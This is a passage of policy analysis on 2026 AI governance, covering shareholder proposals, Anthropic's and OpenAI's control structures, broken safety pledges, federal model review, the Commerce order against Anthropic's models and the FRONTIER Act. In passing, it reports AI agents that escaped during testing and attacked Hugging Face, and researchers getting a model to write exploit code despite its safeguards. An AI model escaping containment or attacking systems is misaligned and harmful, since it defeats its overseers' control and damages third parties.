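Founders' votes explain some of these defeats. Mark Zuckerberg's special shares in Meta carry ten votes each, compared with one for an ordinary share. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 504 million votes for the proposal on training data and 4,447 million against. Zuckerberg controlled about 3,419 million votes. If he cast them all against the proposal, the other shareholders cast about 1,028 million votes against it, and 32.9 per cent of their votes supported it.

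At Alphabet, the ten-vote shares make up 6.9 per cent of all shares and carry 58.9 per cent of the votes. In 2026 a proposal to give every share one vote won 31.1 per cent of the votes, or an estimated 95.9 per cent if the ten-vote shares are excluded. The founders can therefore block the reform that would end their control. Their votes can also keep a proposal off future ballots, because a company may exclude one if investors have recently voted on the subject twice and support was below 15 per cent the last time. Alphabet's training data proposal won about 12 per cent in both 2025 and 2026, so the company could argue that it need not include it again.

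Most outside shareholders also voted against the AI proposals of 2026, though they had been more sympathetic two years earlier. Open MIC's *AI misinformation and disinformation* reports that a 2024 proposal on misinformation won 53.6 per cent of independent votes at Meta and 45.7 per cent at Alphabet. Open MIC, a media and technology advocacy group, helped run the campaign for the proposal. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026.

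Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, thinks investors don't want to overrule a board unless a proposal's sponsor has identified a clear problem. One of its examples is a proposal for an AI advisory council at Amazon that would include workers, which won 0.001 per cent of the vote. But that proposal, United for Respect's *AI Advisory Council Amazon Floor Resolution* (2026), was made from the floor. Most investors vote before the meeting, on a ballot that doesn't list floor proposals, so the result is almost no evidence of what they thought of the idea.

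Large investors' backing has not been enough either. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, and more than 40 other investors supported Zevin's proposal at Alphabet. They were concerned about how governments use Google's cloud and AI, according to Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026). The 40-odd other investors held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05 per cent of the company.

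Shareholders got their best results by bargaining before a vote. The AFL-CIO withdrew proposals at Disney and Comcast after both agreed to disclose more about their use of AI, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Shareholders push for big tech to report on human rights risks*. These agreements count as a mild disclosure constraint. Press reporting, rather than bargaining, led to the change at Microsoft. In September 2025, three months before the vote, the company cut an Israeli military intelligence unit off from some services after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them for surveillance of Palestinian civilians, according to GeekWire.

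None of the proposals in the table dealt with loss of control or dangerous capabilities, the main concerns of AI safety groups. Those groups have had little to do with shareholder campaigns, partly because the two developers they watch most closely were private companies.

### Anthropic's two locks

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, but buyers will have almost no control. Fortune described the arrangement that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through a joint company, hold one special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on nearly everything else.

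Zuckerberg's power depends on keeping his shares, but Anthropic's founders, who have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, can do so without losing any voting power. Their control ends only if the joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. A safety proposal that the founders opposed would fail by 50.1 to 49.9 per cent even if every other shareholder supported it.

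The structure protects Anthropic from investors who want it to move faster, as intended, but equally from those who think it is being reckless. Advocates have to rely on the trustees to use their power over the board, and the trust's terms can be amended.

### OpenAI and the law of charities

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that the non-profit controlled and that limited what investors could earn. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The non-profit would receive shares but give up control.

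Several groups objected to OpenAI's conversion. A coalition of more than 50 Californian charities, including the San Francisco Foundation, argued that OpenAI was about to move charitable wealth into private hands. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, law professors and Geoffrey Hinton signed a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the non-profit in charge. They cared more about who would decide whether a model was safe than about the charitable wealth. Meta, which had an obvious commercial motive, had also urged California to stop the conversion.

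The critics wrote to attorneys general because a charity has no owners who can sue its directors. Money given for a charitable purpose must be used for that purpose, and the law relies mainly on the state attorney general to enforce this on the public's behalf. Kathy Jennings had authority in Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it worked and held its assets. Either could have asked a court to block the conversion, so in practice OpenAI needed the consent of both, and neither needed a new AI law to act.

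OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control, crediting talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The deal closed on 28 October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26 per cent of the company. The two attorneys general let it go ahead on conditions:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
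- The foundation's safety and security committee can require changes, up to stopping a model's release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board but not sit on it.
- The company must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The December 2024 plan is good evidence of what OpenAI would have done if left alone, so the foundation's control is a real constraint. Advocates helped secure that control, although the attorneys general had a duty to review the deal anyway. Public Citizen, a consumer group, doubted that the foundation would control the company in practice. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

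There is no public sign that the conditions have affected a safety decision. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 despite the dispute over its safeguards, and the committee is not known to have delayed that model or any other. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped during testing, whereas the committee's most specific power is over releases. The committee may have prompted OpenAI's two-week pause in some training that August, but nothing published about the pause shows this. Because the committee meets in private, it may also have changed plans that outsiders never saw. Bonta, who had negotiated the conditions, sued OpenAI under other laws in November.

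### Musk's suit and the subpoenas

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and runs a rival AI company. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. OpenAI countersued. It suspected that Musk was behind its other critics, so in 2025 its lawyers subpoenaed at least seven non-profits, including Encode, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation.

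Some had a connection to the case. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request to halt the conversion. But the subpoena that a sheriff's deputy brought to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, also demanded his private communications about SB 53, which Encode was sponsoring at the time. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had reasonable questions about who was funding the groups that had sided with Musk. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that insurers refused to cover his group afterwards.

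A large company can answer legal demands routinely, but they can take up much of the time of a group with only a few staff, even one with nothing to hide. ExxonMobil's 2024 suit against two small investors had a similar effect.

Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who also handled the states' case against Meta. He wanted the company to give up as much as $134 billion. In May the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. It also made the attorneys general's conditions more important, since the best-funded private challenge had failed to change OpenAI's structure.

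### Broken promises

Companies had also made safety promises that no law required. In July 2023, seven companies gave the White House pledges that covered internal and outside testing and the protection of model weights. Nine more had joined by the following summer. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks that defined intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. They had until a summit in Paris the next February to publish the frameworks.

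Advocates and academics checked whether companies had kept their promises. The Midas Project's public tracker of the Seoul promises showed that several companies had missed the deadline. Musk's xAI had published only a draft. The Future of Life Institute began grading companies in 2024. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House pledges and found that they averaged a little over 50 per cent overall and 17 per cent for protecting model weights. Such scores depend on what companies publish, so a secretive company can score badly without having broken its promises.

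AI companies can abandon voluntary promises with few consequences. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to controlling AI much smarter than people. The team responsible broke up within a year, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate.

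A company that breaks a promise can violate deception law, though usually only if the promise mattered to customers' choices. In 2012, for example, Facebook settled federal charges that it had broken its privacy promises and accepted an order to keep them. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the order. The Federal Trade Commission could not have fined it for the later conduct without the first settlement.

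The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 cite its broken promise on computing power. They may find it hardest to show that the promise mattered to customers. A parent choosing a chatbot may have relied on a claim that it was safe for children, but probably never heard how OpenAI divided its computing power. Judges also tend to dismiss vague claims, such as that a company takes safety seriously, as sales talk. Anthropic's public change of policy carries less legal risk than quietly ignoring the old policy would have, because a company that openly drops a promise is hard to accuse of deception.

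Selling shares to the public adds a further legal risk for Anthropic, because investors who buy in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration papers without proving that the company meant to mislead them. A claim about safety testing that causes the company little trouble on its website could lead to expensive lawsuits if it appears in those papers.

### A slowdown that might be illegal

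A company that keeps a burdensome promise can fall behind rivals that made none. In 2026 several company leaders publicly supported slowing AI development, preferably with companies acting together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

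On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. They argued that statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal deal among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and people who overpay as a result can claim three times their losses. The subscribers' difficulty is proving that the companies agreed. Four executives can each say that slowing down would be wise without promising one another anything, and any company may pause on its own. If the companies did agree, good intentions would probably not be a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings.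 The justices held that whether competition is a good thing is for Congress to decide.

Discussing test methods or warning one another about a dangerous flaw would be much less risky for companies than agreeing to delay a model. Amodei's narrow waiver would have suited such talks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a larger request to Congress and federal regulators, for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration replied that the companies wanted to shut out competitors. That suspicion is reasonable, since the leading companies would keep their lead if everyone stopped at once. But it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, and a company could want both safety and protection from competitors.

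Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Federal officials can say that they won't sue over a particular arrangement, but only Congress can stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. Competitors can still lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, because antitrust law does not punish them for petitioning the government.

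## Washington reopens in 2026: model reviews, the midterm elections and a federal bill

Federal policy on frontier AI changed in 2026 largely because one model was skilled at hacking. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software under Project Glasswing. The company thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The Trump administration had played down loss of control in 2025 but kept cyberattacks on its list of "demonstrable risks", so officials could act on Mythos without taking up the rest of the safety movement's agenda.

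### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, as described by Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. He signed a narrower version on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to set up a voluntary review within 60 days:

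1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can prepare their defences early.

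The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release. News reports often describe the period as a review before public release. The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence.

Joe Biden's 2023 order required companies to report test results but not to hand over their models. Under Trump's order, the government seeks access to the models, but companies can decline. The tests cover only hacking, not biological weapons or deceptive models, both of which Biden's order mentioned.

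### The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to Glasswing partners. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

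The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

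Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. A clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)) allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence if an item might otherwise reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

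Neither fits well. A licence requirement applies to exports, and a person who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. A rule about the intelligence services of certain countries is also a poor basis for excluding ordinary foreign users, such as an accountant in Canada.

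The government's best reply is that ordinary access arguably lets a rival extract the technology through distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it, yet the regulations do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing was "novel and uncertain".

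Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the notice procedure that the 2018 act requires, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

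The dispute ended a week later. Lutnick let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. The withdrawal letter says the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments, but it sets no criteria for doing so.

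This was the clearest federal constraint on a frontier developer so far. Anthropic lost more than two weeks of sales of its best model. It also added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It is less clear whether anyone became safer, since other companies' models could do the same things and stayed on sale.

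### The unpublished framework

On 3 August an official confirmed that the voluntary review was ready but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The review was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether participating companies may still share models with foreign governments.

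On 1 September, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices for science policy and cybersecurity to obtain the framework. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) relies on the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to request federal records. The group says models need rigorous testing, but the public should know how officials decide. The act exempts classified material, so even if the group wins, it might obtain the procedure but not the hacking scores that trigger it.

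Adam Conner, who wrote the October article, had already argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary in name only. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and bases its argument on the sequence. The government pulled Anthropic's models in June. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group instead of to everyone as planned. Sam Altman called this "bad news". The wider launch came only after the administration approved it in July.

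This is a persuasive account of the pressure on developers, but it goes too far as a description of the law. No published rule requires a company to get approval before releasing a model, and OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step. A company refusing a request and releasing its model anyway would be the decisive test. Until that happens, developers have only the Anthropic letter to help them guess the consequences of refusing.

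Secrecy also makes it hard to tell caution from favouritism. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Conner worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies another weakness, which is that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The federation proposes that independent, federally funded research centres check the assessments and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners.

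### What part advocates played

Safety groups had wanted the government to test models before release since 2023, and in June 2026 a hostile administration adopted a version of that policy. But there is little evidence that the groups caused this. A model's abilities alarmed national security officials, and a company's report prompted the Commerce letter. Anthropic, which the policy would affect, says it worked with officials for ten weeks as they developed the approach in the June order. The documented lobbying from outside came from technology leaders who reportedly wanted the order weakened.

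The groups' contribution was probably earlier and less direct. They had not won the argument in Washington, but their campaign to preserve the federal testing institute, now called CAISI, had helped it survive. When officials changed their minds and suddenly wanted to examine a model, they had staff who knew how. Anthropic describes its new commitments as building on nearly two years of tests with the government.

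Kitschelt's distinction between a state's openness to demands and its capacity to act explains why 2026 felt different from 2023. Biden's officials often met safety advocates, but his order did not let officials stop a release. Lutnick's department took two models offline in an evening, without a hearing or a published standard. Washington had become much more able to act, or at least more willing to stretch the powers it had, but only a little more open. Safety groups could not use the new power because they could not see the rules or formally request a review.

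### Money in the midterm elections

Congress was a more promising target, and both sides tried to influence who was elected to it. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, faced Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour regulation. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given Public First $20 million. The contest was therefore partly among AI companies and their investors, with safety advocates on one side.

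The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for a House seat in Manhattan. Outside spending over his candidacy totaled $21.3 million. Leading the Future had named him as its first target, and its affiliate's advertisements attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for immigration authorities, rather than his AI law. This suggests the industry did not think AI safety rules were unpopular with voters.

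Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. The result is weak evidence of what voters thought about AI money, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and most voters were focused on other issues.

Individual races are no better as evidence. Suppose a group backs 20 candidates, mostly favourites and candidates in safe seats, and 18 win. If 17 would have won anyway, the group's money changed one result, though it will advertise a 90 per cent success rate. When two groups spend on opposite sides, as they did over Bores, their efforts may cancel out, and the result reflects only their net effect. A better test would compare similar close races with and without the money.

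Campaign spending can also affect legislation without changing an election result. A legislator who has watched a colleague face millions of dollars in attack advertisements may drop a bill before making it public.

Figures for "tech money" sometimes combine money spent by Leading the Future and by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency companies' super PAC. The two groups share a major donor, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but Fairshake's spending was about cryptocurrency law, so adding it to the AI total would exaggerate how much was spent to influence AI policy.

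### The FRONTIER Act

Two days after Trump's June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft AI bill that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan followed on 23 July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the bill, credited researchers and civil society advocates with improving it. Advocates therefore have a stronger claim to have shaped this bill than to have shaped the White House's review.

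The bill places more duties on larger companies, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Companies in each size tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
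| Large frontier | also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards; pass through a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large frontier | also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion | hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

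The bill goes further than California's SB 53. SB 53 makes a company keep its own promises, but the bill would also have a federal official set minimum standards for those promises, and the largest developers would need an outsider to judge whether their precautions work. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation for each day it continues, so a breach lasting a month could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also counts any loss of control of a model as a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt, and would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

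The bill has weak points. Safeguards would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and a developer could always claim large benefits. The verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the law would not cover models trained with less computing power, however dangerous they were.

The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", using the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53. A provisional order could last 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing where the secretary would have to justify it. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless renewed. These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a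 model on that ground.

That looks like a partial answer to the Anthropic letter. Lutnick acted on grounds of export and foreign intelligence, not imminent catastrophe, and a future secretary could try the same. A company also could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A model could stay offline for 45 days before a judge reviewed the order, more than twice as long as Fable did.

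### Trading state powers for a federal law

In return, states would lose the power to impose their own duties on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting concerning catastrophic risk. According to Trahan's summary, this would affect California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, and laws that protect children. The suits over chatbots and teenagers could continue, and California's case against OpenAI probably could too, because it relies on unfair competition and nuisance law.

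The sponsors argue that companies need one standard instead of up to fifty. Safety advocates have their own reasons to want a federal law. Only Washington can order a model offline nationally or compare it with classified intelligence. A statute would also replace the improvised review of 2026 with published procedures. Anthropic has asked for that, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". States would keep some role, because their attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports and sue under the federal act.

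One safety group said the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general had already fought the moratoriums of 2025, and privacy groups such as EPIC have consistently opposed preemption. The opponents' strongest argument concerns enforcement. An under secretary chosen by the commerce secretary would write the rules and license the verifiers. If a later administration lost interest, states could not step in as they did when the Federal Trade Commission retreated in the 1980s. State attorneys general also could not sue over a violation while a federal lawsuit over it was pending, even a weak one.

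The bill gives large developers a year to publish their frameworks but does not delay its limits on states, so the state laws could lose force months before the federal duties begin. The July bill's limits also have no end date, whereas the June draft would have restricted states for three years.

A November proposal for floor preemption would remove most of these objections. Federal duties would be a minimum, so Illinois could keep its audits and California could tighten its definition of an incident without asking Congress. But the proposal would also remove most of what the companies want from the deal, because a developer that had to meet the federal rules and three or more stricter state ones would gain no uniformity.

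Anti-smoking leaders lost years by holding out in 1998. The carbon market bill of 2010 would have taken away a power that environmental groups had already won in court. The AI bargain resembles the carbon bill if the federal law bars states from setting stricter rules, because state laws are already starting to take effect. Refusing the bargain would resemble the tobacco case if Congress passes no law and state fines stay as small as they are.

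House committees had approved 11 AI bills by 17 September, but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. Democrats will have more say over the terms of preemption, but they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.
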